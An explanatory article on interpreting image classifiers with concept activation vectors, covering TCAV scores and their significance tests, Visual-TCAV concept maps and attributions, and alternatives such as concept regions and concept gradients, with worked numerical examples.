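Here ∇h(a) is the gradient, a list of how fast the class score changes as each activation increases. Its dot product with v is S, the rate at which the score changes along the CAV. Kim and colleagues call S the conceptual sensitivity. If S is positive, a little more of the concept would raise the class score for that image.

An image can rank first for a concept and have a sensitivity of zero. Take the CAV (0.8, 0.6) again, call it "striped", and suppose the zebra score is

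h(a) = 3 × (channel 1) − 4 × (channel 2)

The gradient is (3, −4), so the sensitivity is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Image b, with activations (8, 6), has a perfect concept score of 1. If we move it 0.1 along the CAV, to (8.08, 6.06), its zebra score stays at zero. The zebra score depends on both channels, but moving along the stripes direction doesn't change it.

Suppose a second network is identical up to this layer but has a plus sign where the first has a minus. Any ranking based on this layer's activations is the same for both networks, but the second network's sensitivity to stripes is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8.

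### The TCAV score

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive. In one run, Martin found that 146 of 150 zebra pictures had a positive sensitivity to stripes, a score of 0.97. Because the score uses only the sign of S, a class that barely responds to a concept can score as high as one that depends on it heavily. Kim and colleagues noted that the score could include the size of S, but they chose the share because it is easy to interpret.

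Tests on two widely used classifiers showed the expected links between red and fire engines, stripes and zebras, and Siberian huskies and dogsleds, but also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". With only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, "arms" was more important to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, which fits earlier work in which artificial images of dumbbells included an arm.

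They also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the concepts doctors rely on had high scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a more severe grade also had a fairly high score, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight for grade 1. A ranking could have found the photographs with these aneurysms, but it couldn't have linked the aneurysms to the mistake.

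Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for "dog" across all 1,000 of ResNet50's classes, measuring sensitivities on pictures of dogs rather than on each class's own pictures. The scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and mostly close to 0.5 for other classes. This pattern appeared with every kind of vector they tried, but not in some late layers. A score of 0.7 for such an obviously relevant concept suggests that we shouldn't expect scores near 1 even when a concept matters.

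Martin's "banded" vector sorted the zebra pictures well, but its TCAV score for "zebra" was 0, so the network seems to represent banding without using it to predict "zebra". Martin took the score to mean that banding contributed little to the prediction. But by definition, a score of 0 means that, for every picture, more banding would have lowered the zebra probability or left it unchanged. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score can't distinguish between these two cases. TCAV scores in this layer also vary a lot between runs, so some of the result may be due to chance.

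A sensitivity also describes only a very small step. Martin tried larger steps by adding growing multiples of a CAV to the activations. Adding the "striped" vector made the network classify pictures of horses as zebras. Adding enough of the "sky" vector made it classify every picture as "ear" (of corn). Large steps can take the activations far from anything a real photograph would produce.

### Repeated training as a test of significance

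The sensitivity in the two-channel example is zero because the vector is exactly (0.8, 0.6). If training gives (0.81, 0.59) instead, the sensitivity is 3 × 0.81 − 4 × 0.59 = 0.07. The gradient in this network is the same for every image, so every sensitivity is positive and the TCAV score is 1. With (0.79, 0.61), the sensitivity is −0.07 and the score is 0, even though all three vectors would rank images almost identically.

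Kim and colleagues' repeated training guards against such accidents. Each new negative set gives another TCAV score, and a t-test compares the mean of all n scores with 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √n)

They accept the concept as related to the class if t is far enough from zero in either direction. Because they test more than one hypothesis, they halve the usual significance threshold, so a 5% threshold becomes 2.5% and t has to be beyond about ±2.3.

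Martin's 100 single-SVM scores for stripes and zebras give t = (0.83 − 0.5) / (0.054 / √100) = 61 in the middle layer. In the late layer, t = (0.48 − 0.5) / (0.284 / √100) = −0.7, so the concept fails the test. Both calculations treat the 100 scores as independent, although some shared negative images. Kim and colleagues report that the test also removed misleading results from their own experiments, such as high scores for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

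However, the test is easy to pass. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.284, a mean score of 0.53 would be enough. The runs also share the same concept images, so the scores can agree because of something else those images have in common. If the sensitivity is exactly zero for every image, each run gives a score of 0 rather than 0.5, which would count as strong evidence of a negative effect under the test.

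Researchers disagree about how to get a reliable score from a fixed number of example images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several small runs, whereas Schnoor and colleagues argue in *α-TCAV* for training one vector on all the images. Splitting the images makes each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5.

As an example using their formulas, suppose the true sensitivity for one picture is positive and twice as large as the random error from training on all the images. A single vector trained on all of them gets the sign right 98% of the time. If we split the images among four vectors, each has twice the error and gets the sign right 84% of the time, so the picture's average score falls from 0.98 to 0.84. The variance of the score rises slightly, from 0.022 to 0.033. But for a picture with no true sensitivity, splitting cuts the variance from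 0.25 to about 0.06. Averaging therefore helps most with the borderline pictures that Wenkmann and Garreau were concerned about.

Schnoor and colleagues' solution is to replace each picture's vote of 0 or 1 with

Φ(S / τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of the picture's sensitivity that results from uncertainty about the vector, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, a sensitivity equal to τ counts as 0.84, and one three times as large as τ counts as 0.999. If the errors follow a bell curve and we have no prior expectation either way, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a gentler version of the curve, they match the average score from the split images, and in their model the variance is about a third lower.

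The smooth score solves the problem of near-zero votes, but it measures how sure we are of the sign rather than how much the concept matters. As the number of training images grows, τ shrinks, so even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually counts as almost 1.

### A test with known answers

TCAV scores are hard to check because we rarely know what a network relies on. To try to get round this, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For each network, they set a different chance that a random word such as "rabbit" would replace the correct caption. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave an approximate measure of what it relied on, to compare with its TCAV scores. They made one vector for each class's pictures and another for its captions. For the caption vectors, they used images in which they had shuffled all the pixels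 outside the caption.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the score for the picture concept rose too. The test was small, with three classes and four networks, but the scores followed a known change in what the networks used.

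The heatmap study, in which online workers were right 52% of the time, used two networks, one trained with entirely correct captions and the other with entirely random ones. Each worker saw maps from only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and heatmap type. In each task, workers looked at four pictures, then rated from 1 to 10 how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either showed no significant difference or favoured the wrong answer. For cabs, workers who saw maps from the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more, although the picture actually mattered more. Whenever one type of heatmap led to the right answer, the other type did not.

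Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, whose scores were correct for cabs. But the workers had to estimate importance from coloured pixels, while TCAV was given a vector for each of the two possible answers. No workers saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how well people would understand them. It also doesn't test whether TCAV would have helped someone who had never thought of the captions, since TCAV can only test concepts that the user supplies.

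## How does the vector become a map of where a concept appears?

An image's concept score comes from a dot product, which is a sum over every position in the layer's grid. We can therefore split the score into one contribution per position and draw these contributions as a map.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define the contribution of position (h, w) as

φ(h, w) = Σ_c v(c, h, w) × a(c, h, w)

where a is the activation of channel c at that position, v is the CAV's weight for it, and Σ_c adds up the channels. Adding up φ over all positions gives the dot product. A pooled vector has the same weights everywhere, so only the activations vary from one position to the next.

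Suppose a pooled vector has the weights (0.8, −0.6) and the grid has just two positions:

- left, with activations (5, 0): 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4
- right, with activations (1, 5): 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.2

The dot product is 4 − 2.2 = 1.8. Pooling first gives the same result, because the channel totals are (6, 5) and 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.8.

To get the cosine similarity used for ranking, we divide 1.8 by the length of the vector, which is 1, and by the length of the pooled activations, which is √61, or about 7.8. This gives 0.23. The same division turns the two contributions shown in the map into 0.51 and −0.28, which add up to the 0.23 used for ranking. The pattern of the map doesn't change, because the values at every position in an image are divided by the same number.

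### Why a faint texture can outrank a clear object

The total doesn't depend on how the contributions are spread over the image. For example, a 3 × 3 grid might have one channel for stripes and one for background, with a "striped" vector of (1, 0). One image is a close-up of faintly striped cloth, with activations of (2, 1) at all nine positions. The other shows a distant but very clear zebra, with activations of (10, 0) at one position and (0, 2) at the other eight.

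| | Striped cloth | Distant zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution of any position | 2 | 10 |
| Dot product | 18 | 10 |
| Cosine similarity, pooled activations | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Cosine similarity, flattened activations | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The zebra image has by far the brightest spot on its map, but the cloth image ranks higher on all three scores. Dividing by the length of the activations doesn't put the zebra image ahead, because its background adds to that length without adding to the dot product.

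Flattening widens the gap. To compare a pooled vector with flattened activations, we repeat its weights at every position. The cosine is then 1 only if the activations are the same at every position and proportional to the weights, so an image scores highest when the concept fills it evenly from edge to edge. This fits one of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' rankings for "car", which has shiny close-ups at the top.

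This order suits someone who wants the most striped pictures, but not someone who wants every picture with a zebra in it. For the second purpose, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest pooling by the highest value in each activation map, which should stay the same when an object gets smaller. They didn't test this, but in the example this pooling gives (2, 1) for the cloth and (10, 2) for the zebra, so the zebra ranks higher, with a cosine of 0.98 compared with 0.89 for the cloth.

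### Where to put zero

A classifier's output is v · a + b, so a map of the dot product leaves out the constant b. This matters when b is large. Suppose four positions contribute 4, 3, 3 and 2, totaling 12, and b is −14. The output is −2, so the classifier labels the concept absent, even though every position on the map is positive.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues correct for this by dividing the constant equally among the positions:

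φ*(h, w) = φ(h, w) + b / (H × W)

Here H and W are the height and width of the grid. In the example, each position gets −3.5, which changes the contributions to 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. They now add up to −2, the classifier's output, and only one position is still positive. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then enlarge the map to the size of the image, blur it slightly and hide the negative values.

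Taking a difference of means gives a vector but no constant b, so b is chosen to put the boundary halfway between the scores of the two means. If the average concept image scores 10 and the average negative image scores 4, the boundary is at 7 and b is −7.

The equal split is a convention. It moves zero by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't change which position is brightest, but it determines how much of the image stays visible once the negative values are removed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention the alternative of subtracting the average activation at each position before applying the weights, which requires an extra set of images to calculate the averages.

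In their maps for "car", an ordinary classifier vector often produced the brightest areas around the wheels and the road beneath them. A vector trained on outlines of cars highlighted the cars more evenly.

### Earlier ways of locating a concept

Kim and colleagues flattened the activation maps and described conceptual sensitivity as one number per concept for a whole input, whereas a saliency map has a value for each pixel. They did not claim that a CAV could locate a concept. A flattened vector has a contribution at each position, but TCAV does not use these contributions separately.

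Zhou and colleagues mapped class scores back to image positions in 2015, before CAVs existed, with a technique called class activation mapping. Their networks summed each activation map in the last convolutional layer over all positions, then computed the class score as a weighted sum of those totals. Applying the same weights at each position, before summing over positions, gave a map of the regions that raised the class score. Replacing the class's weights with a pooled CAV gives a concept map.

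Some of the first concept maps were computed over the image's pixels instead. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. Theirs was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and used 400 numbers, which had no spatial layout that could be drawn as a map. They took the difference of means between, for example, smiling faces and other faces, and used its dot product with an image's 400 numbers as the concept score. Their map was the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels.

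The maps for "hat" highlighted hats clearly. For "smiling", one gradient method emphasised the mouth and chin, and another the teeth and cheeks. Brocki and Chung also added coloured squares to some photographs and retrained the network on them. The concept score separated pictures with a blue or black square from pictures without one, but the map for black squares failed to highlight the square. They blame the gradient calculation, since the score had worked. A blank area on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

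In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) compared gradients with a more direct method called occlusion. They moved a black patch 30 pixels wide across the image in ten-pixel steps and recorded how much the concept classifier's score changed at each position. For the gradient versions, they kept only the activations with the largest weights in the CAV and traced those back to the pixels.

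To check the maps, Lucieri and colleagues generated images of small geometric shapes inside larger ones, modelled on skin lesions, and recorded where each of ten kinds of shape appeared. They kept the brightest 2% of each map and measured recall, the share of the shape's marked area that this part of the map covered. Recall averaged 68% for occlusion, compared with 38% and 36% for the two gradient versions. Even the occlusion maps matched the shapes only loosely, with an overlap of 26% of the combined area of the map and the marked shape, although the researchers consider this measure imperfect for such coarse maps.

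SE-ResNeXt-50 had the best maps but the least accurate concept classifiers. Their accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 86% in VGG16. With only three networks, this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to judge a map by its classifier's accuracy.

Lucieri and colleagues also made maps for a network trained to classify faces by gender. The classifiers for facial hair were each more than 80% accurate, but the maps for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to detect facial hair without distinguishing its styles, because the distinction did not help it classify gender.

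A later method, *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023), splits an image into patches of similar pixels and uses a CAV to measure how closely each patch matches the concept.

### How Visual-TCAV draws a concept map

De Santis and colleagues returned to the layer's own grid with Visual-TCAV, which maps where a concept appears and then estimates how much the concept contributed to a class prediction. The method works on any layer of a convolutional network that outputs activation maps.

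The first step is to take the difference between the layer's mean activations on the concept images and on the negative images. De Santis and colleagues usually used 30 to 200 concept images and 500 random photographs as negatives. The difference has the same size as the layer's output. They average it over all positions, which evens out any spatial dependence and leaves a pooled vector with one weight per channel. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that pooling the activations before subtracting the means gives the same direction.

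The second step is to multiply each activation map by its channel's weight, add up the results at every position, and replace negative values with zero:

M = max(0, Σ_c p_c × F_c)

F_c is the activation map of channel c, and p_c is the channel's weight. In the two-position example, the contributions were 4 and −2.2, so the map shows 4 on the left and 0 on the right.

Removing the negative values makes the map easier to read, but the remaining values no longer add up to the score. They total 4, while the score is 1.8. If the right-hand activations were (1, 15) instead of (1, 5), that position would contribute −8.2 and the score would fall to −4.2, but the map would look the same. Two images with identical concept maps can therefore be far apart in a ranking. A zero on the map can also mean either that the position has no activations that matter to the vector or that it has strong activations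 that count against the concept.

The third step is to set the colour scale. A simple choice would be to make each map's highest value 1 and its lowest 0, but then every map would have a bright spot, even if the concept was absent. De Santis and colleagues take the scale from the example images instead. They make a map for every concept image and negative image, summarise each map in one number, and take the median for each set. The median for the negative images, ℓ, becomes 0 on the scale, and the median for the concept images, u, becomes 1:

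M̂ = (M − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

Values below ℓ become 0, and values above u become 1. If ℓ is 1 and u is 5, the 4 on the left becomes 0.75, and the right-hand position stays at 0. A value near 1 means the position responds as strongly as the highlighted parts of a typical concept image, so maps of different images are comparable.

The contraharmonic mean summarises each map as a single number, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. For a map with the values 4, 1, 1 and 0, this is 18 / 6 = 3, compared with an ordinary mean of 1.5 and a maximum of 4. Large areas of weak activation lower the contraharmonic mean less than they lower an ordinary mean, and it depends less on any single position than the maximum does.

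*ConEx* reuses this kind of pooled map, with vectors learned from cut-out parts of images rather than whole ones.

### From where to how much

A concept map, like a ranking, doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. De Santis and colleagues estimate how much a concept contributed to a class score by combining the map with integrated gradients, an existing method for dividing an output among the numbers that produced it.

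An ordinary gradient can miss an activation that has already had its full effect. Suppose a class score rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is 0, although the activation is responsible for the whole increase. Integrated gradients takes the average gradient on the way from 0 to 3, which is 1/3, and multiplies it by 3, which gives the correct total of 1. For a layer with many activations, the formula for activation a_j is

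IG_j = a_j × (average of ∂h/∂a_j as all activations grow from zero to their actual values)

where h is the class score before the network turns it into a probability. These values add up to the difference between the actual class score and the score with every activation at zero.

De Santis and colleagues keep only the positive values, because they are interested in evidence for the class. They also rescale them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose score rose the most, and to proportionally less for other classes. They then remove the negative weights from the pooled vector and divide the rest by the largest. Finally, they multiply everything together:

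concept attribution = Σ over positions of [M̂ × Σ_c (rescaled weight × rescaled IG)]

In the example, the rescaled weights are (1, 0) and the normalised map is 0.75 on the left and 0 on the right. Suppose the rescaled IG values for the predicted class are (0.5, 0) on the left and (0.1, 0.4) on the right. The attribution is 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.375. The right side adds nothing because the map is zero there, even though half the evidence for the class came from it.

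Averaging attributions over many images, typically 200, gives a score for a whole class. If a concept appears in only some of a class's images, such as pews in pictures of churches, De Santis and colleagues average over only those images so that the score doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

Attributions can also help explain individual mistakes. One network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the attribution for "spotted" was more than half of the dalmatian score. A TCAV score couldn't have shown this, because it describes a whole class of images.

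An attribution of 0.375 doesn't mean that stripes caused 37.5% of the decision. The figure depends on the map's colour scale and on dividing the weights by the largest one. Concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can also overlap, so the same evidence can count towards both. De Santis and colleagues warn against adding attributions together.

Some other choices matter less. Replacing the zero starting point with average activations or random noise changed the attributions by less than 0.03 on average in each of three networks. Approximating the average gradient with 20 steps instead of 300 changed them by less than 0.002 and cut the time for one concept and class in ResNet50V2 from about six and a half minutes to just over two. Using 30 example images instead of the full set (120 for "striped", 75 for "steeple") gave an average error below 0.01.

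### The coloured-tag experiment

To test whether attributions match what a network relies on, De Santis and colleagues adapted Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. They used the same three classes but replaced the captions with tags: a "Z" in a purple square for zebras, a "T" in a magenta square for taxis and a "C" in a cyan square for cucumbers. Each tag had a random size and position. They trained five small networks on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images had the correct tag.

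Each network then received 200 test images per class with the wrong tags, so taxis had a Z, cucumbers had a T and zebras had a C. A network would classify these images correctly only if it relied on the objects instead of the tags.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly misclassified as taxis. As accuracy on cucumbers dropped, the attribution for the cucumber dropped and the attribution for the T rose. The same happened with zebras and the C. Taxis stayed easy to recognise until every training image had a tag, and the attribution for the taxi fell to nearly zero only in the network trained only on tagged images.

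The purple Z was an exception. The network trained entirely on tagged images had not learned it, and instead classified anything without a C or a T as a zebra. The attribution for the Z was correctly close to zero. But none of the concept attributions could show the network's rule, because Visual-TCAV measures positive evidence from activations that are present, and this network relied on the absence of two tags. De Santis and colleagues inferred the rule from how the network classified images.

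TCAV scores matched the results for the network trained without tags, as they were high for the objects and about 0.5 or lower for the tags. In the other networks, the scores were high for both, even as accuracy on wrongly tagged images fell. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV using only the sign of each sensitivity.

This is good evidence that attributions capture something TCAV scores miss, although the test was favourable. The tags were simple and brightly coloured, and De Santis and colleagues measured attributions in the last convolutional layer of small networks, where little of the network remained to trace through.

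They ran a different test on larger networks, with 49 pairs of concepts and classes. At each position in the last layer, they measured how far the activations extended along the pooled vector, compared with the average for random images. They then removed the excess in ten steps and recorded the class score. Removing the concept with the highest attribution should lower the score the most. In ResNet50V2, the average score during removal was 14.2 for the top concept, 18.4 for the second and 18.9 for the third. The order matched the attributions perfectly in three of the four networks and mostly in the fourth, Inception v3.

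The removal used the same pooled vector as the attribution, so the test shows that the network uses that direction. The result could be just as good even if the "spotted" vector actually represented something else, such as short fur.

### How closely the maps fit the tags

De Santis and colleagues also used the tags to check location, because they knew where they had placed each one. For each tag, they made maps for 200 images that contained it and 200 that didn't, using the last three convolutional layers of the network trained entirely on tagged images. They measured the overlap between map and tag by dividing the shared area by the combined area, with an adjustment for partial brightness, so that a perfect match scores 1. They also measured the average brightness of maps for images without the tag, which should be 0.

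The table compares four ways of setting the colour scale. The first three take it from the example images, and the last runs it from each map's own lowest value to its highest.

| Colour scale | Overlap, C | Overlap, T | Brightness without tag, C | Brightness without tag, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraharmonic mean | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
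| Each map's own range | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.441 | 0.267 |

The last row shows why the scale matters. Stretching each map separately gave almost as much overlap when the tag was present, but when the tag was absent, the maps still averaged about a quarter of full brightness or more. Anyone looking at such a map would think the network had found a tag. The contraharmonic mean and the maximum almost eliminated this problem and performed similarly.

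An overlap of about 0.45 means the maps were in roughly the right place but didn't trace the tags closely. For the Z, the overlap was zero or almost zero with every scale, as expected if the network hadn't learned that tag. De Santis and colleagues exclude it from the comparison for this reason.

These scores are for coloured squares. On photographs, the evidence is mostly examples judged by eye, and the maps don't always look right. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used Visual-TCAV to draw maps for GoogLeNet, combining the maps from all the layers studied. With an ordinary CAV for each layer, the map for "striped" in a picture of a zebra also highlighted parts of the sky and the surroundings. When these CAVs were replaced with vectors that drew on all the layers, the map concentrated more on the zebra's body. The paper shows similar improvements for cobwebs and honeycombs, but doesn't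 measure overlap for any of the three concepts.

### Comparison with ordinary heatmaps

De Santis and colleagues also tested whether Visual-TCAV communicates what matters to a network better than two kinds of heatmap do. They compared it with integrated gradients, applied to the pixels, and with Grad-CAM, which weights each activation map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the maps. A Grad-CAM heatmap is built like a concept map, but its weights represent a class.

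They explained the decisions of two networks on 60 images of cucumbers and taxis. The network trained without tags relied more on the object, and the one trained with tags on every image relied more on the tag. They showed each image and its explanation to GPT-5, a language model that can read images, and asked whether the object or the tag appeared more responsible for the decision. An answer of "don't know" counted as wrong.

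| Explanation | Correct | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.8% | 0% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, even with 60 images, but the comparison was uneven. For Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 saw two explanations, one for the object and one for the tag, each with example images of the concept and its attribution for each class. It could answer correctly just by picking the larger number. For the other methods, it saw a single heatmap and had to judge which part was brighter. Part of Grad-CAM's disadvantage comes from counting "don't know" as an error. When GPT-5 chose between the object and the tag, it was right about 84% of the time with Grad-CAM.

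De Santis and colleagues compare the result with Kim and colleagues' heatmap study. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because De Santis and colleagues used a language model instead of the online workers in Kim's study. How well people would read a concept map remains untested. The experiment does show that the attributions were nearly always in the right order for two networks whose behaviour was already clear.

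## Is a concept one direction, and the same one in every layer?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. It is still a common starting point, for example in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). The usual test for a particular concept is whether a linear classifier can separate images that show it from images that don't. Researchers draw two inferences from this test, and both can be wrong. They take success as evidence that the network represents the concept as a direction, and, according to Schmalwasser and colleagues, they assume that failure means the network hasn't adequately learned the concept.

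### What separating the images shows

Separating the training images proves little when the layer has more dimensions than there are images. This problem fades as images are added. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary in d dimensions can still produce exactly half of the possible two-group splits of 2(d + 1) points, if the points have no special alignment. For a pooled layer with 2,048 channels, that is 4,098 images, far more than most concept sets contain.

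Accuracy on new images is much better evidence, but it only shows that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from those without it, which is possible even if the concept has several directions. Suppose plain images have activations (0, 0), striped animals (4, 0) and striped fabrics (0, 4). The CAV (0.71, 0.71) separates both striped groups from the plain images and ranks them correctly, since its dot product is 2.8 with either striped group and 0 with plain images. But adding stripes changes only the first channel for animals and only the second for fabrics. Moving a plain image's activations along the CAV changes both channels equally, taking them towards (2, 2), where there are no real images.

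*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) found this kind of split in real networks. It covered ten families of concepts and 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of numbers. For example, it compared the change from two to three in handwritten digits with the same change in hand gestures. Within one kind of image, nearly all the models had a statistically significant direction for the change, but several models had separate directions for the same concept in different kinds of images. Models whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image were more likely to share them across kinds, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.89 depending on the concept.

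In theory, some networks should develop shared directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that handles new combinations of concepts must represent each image as a sum of one contribution per concept, with different concepts at right angles. Networks may therefore acquire a single direction for a concept as they generalise better, so we have to check for it in each network.

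### A concept in two clusters

Sometimes there isn't even a flat boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. We can draw a version of their example with two channels:

- tigers at (−4, 0)
- lions at (0, 1)
- cows at (0, −1)
- zebras at (4, 0)

A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so the network can classify them all correctly. But the striped animals are on either side of the plain ones. The striped and plain animals both have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. A linear classifier can at best separate one striped group from the rest, and so classify three out of four animals correctly.

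If the CAV points towards the zebras, it is (1, 0). The dot products are then 4 for zebras, 0 for lions and cows, and −4 for tigers, so a ranking by stripes puts the tigers last. A small step along this vector moves a lion towards the zebras but a tiger towards the lions, which makes the tiger less striped. The network still represents stripes in an orderly way, since no striped animal is close to a plain one. Training didn't require it to put both striped animals on the same side, because the labels were only the animals' names.

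### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution is to represent a concept as a region of the activation space, which can have several separate parts. For any activations a, they define a concept density:

density(a) = (average closeness to the concept examples) − (average closeness to the negative examples)

Suppose closeness is e^(−0.1 × squared distance), so that it falls with distance, and we use one example of each animal. A new tiger at (−4, 0) then has a density of 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, and a new lion at (0, 1) has 0.18 − 0.84 = −0.65, with each number rounded separately. The region consists of every point with positive density, so it includes tigers as well as zebras. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with an SVM that uses the same kind of closeness, which is faster because it needs only some of the examples.

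They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds, using 200 concept examples and 200 negative examples each time. The regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. They explain this with Cover's theorem, because later layers have fewer dimensions, which makes linear separation harder. That can't be the full explanation, since the theorem is about separating the training examples rather than classifying new ones.

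They also replaced the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. They compared both measures with how many of the class's images people had labelled as showing the concept. The correlations for the region measure were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. However, this comparison favours regions because it measures whether a concept is present in a class, while TCAV is designed to measure whether the network's output is sensitive to the concept.

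A region doesn't provide a vector of weights to apply at each position, so drawing a map requires a separate heatmap method. We can still rank images by density, but the order depends on how quickly closeness falls with distance.

Some concepts don't need the extra flexibility. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer using patient data, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear boundary to identify each of five cancer grades, with 90% to 100% accuracy on new patients.

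### A direction that changes from image to image

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the idea of a direction but let it vary. They train a second network to predict the concept, starting from a copy of the original, and use its gradient at each image as the concept direction. If g is the second network's concept output and h is the original network's class score, the effect of the concept on the class is

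(∇g · ∇h) / ‖∇g‖²

In the animal example, suppose the zebra score h is channel 1 and g is the square of channel 1, so stripes increase in both directions from the centre. At (1, 0), ∇g is (2, 0) and ∇h is (1, 0), so the effect is 2 / 4 = 0.5. At (−1, 0), ∇g is (−2, 0) and the effect is −0.5. Adding stripes therefore raises the first image's zebra score but lowers the second's, making the second image more like a tiger. A single CAV would give both images the same sensitivity. If g is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the formula gives TCAV's conceptual sensitivity apart from a scaling factor.

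Bai and colleagues first tested this on a small network with two concepts, each a sine function of one input, whose true effects on the output they knew. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.035 to 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. But each sine only rises over the range of inputs they used, so sorting by the input would put every example in the right order. A curved concept can therefore make estimates of its effect less accurate even when examples can still be ranked correctly.

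They then ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape, by their importance to a network's classification of each bird, and measured what share of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. Concept gradients found about 98% of them in each of three networks, while TCAV found between 61% and 73%. The paper's introduction gives a smaller advantage of 6% when each method uses its best layer, and 30% when averaged over layers. The two methods are equivalent in the final layer. As with regions, the test assumes that the attributes a bird has are the ones that matter to the network.

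This method requires a second network and enough labelled images to train it. The result is also harder to interpret, because retraining could teach the second network a concept that the original never represented. A linear classifier is less able to learn such a concept, which is one reason to use one despite its limits.

### Boundary vectors and larger steps

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) still uses one direction for each pair of concepts but learns it differently. The method pairs nearby activations on opposite sides of the boundary between two concepts, takes the difference within each pair, and looks for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. Walker tested it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, a step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more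 than a step along the CAV did.

Boundary vectors were also more consistent when added together. For example, the sum of the vectors from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1 was more often closest to the vector from 3 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because differences of means always pass this test before scaling: (mean of 1 − mean of 2) + (mean of 2 − mean of 3) is exactly mean of 1 − mean of 3.

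Boundary vectors don't solve the tiger and zebra problem. Walker states that the method needs the concepts to be linearly separable and each concept's activations to be fairly uniform. Walker also found that vectors of both kinds generally had more influence when the activations were more uniform. Digits are also an easy case, since the network was trained to separate them. The search for pairs is slow for large sets because its running time grows with the square of the number of examples.

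Some errors that look like failures of the direction come from the layers after it. TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step along the direction, so it misses any bend in the class score further along. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use ordinary CAVs but take a larger step and record the change in class probability. To check the results, they changed the contrast of lymph node images by 3% and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Their method ordered pairs of images correctly by sensitivity 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV. For textures on pictures of clothing, the figures were 64% and 53%.

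Larger steps also cause a problem if the concept follows a curve. In text-to-image models, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that when activations moved steadily along one direction, the old attribute stayed in place for a while and then suddenly changed to the new one. Other recent methods move along a curve fitted through the activations of several concept examples, which keeps the activations closer to those the model normally produces.

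### What it means for layers to agree

Even if a concept has one direction in each layer, the directions may not have the same meaning. We can't compare them with cosine similarity, because the layers have different channels and often different sizes. Nicolson and colleagues compare their effects instead. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations a into the later layer's, u the CAV in the earlier layer and v the CAV in the later one. The two CAVs are consistent if, for every input,

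f(a + u) = f(a) + v

In other words, adding the concept early and letting the network process the result should be the same as adding it late.

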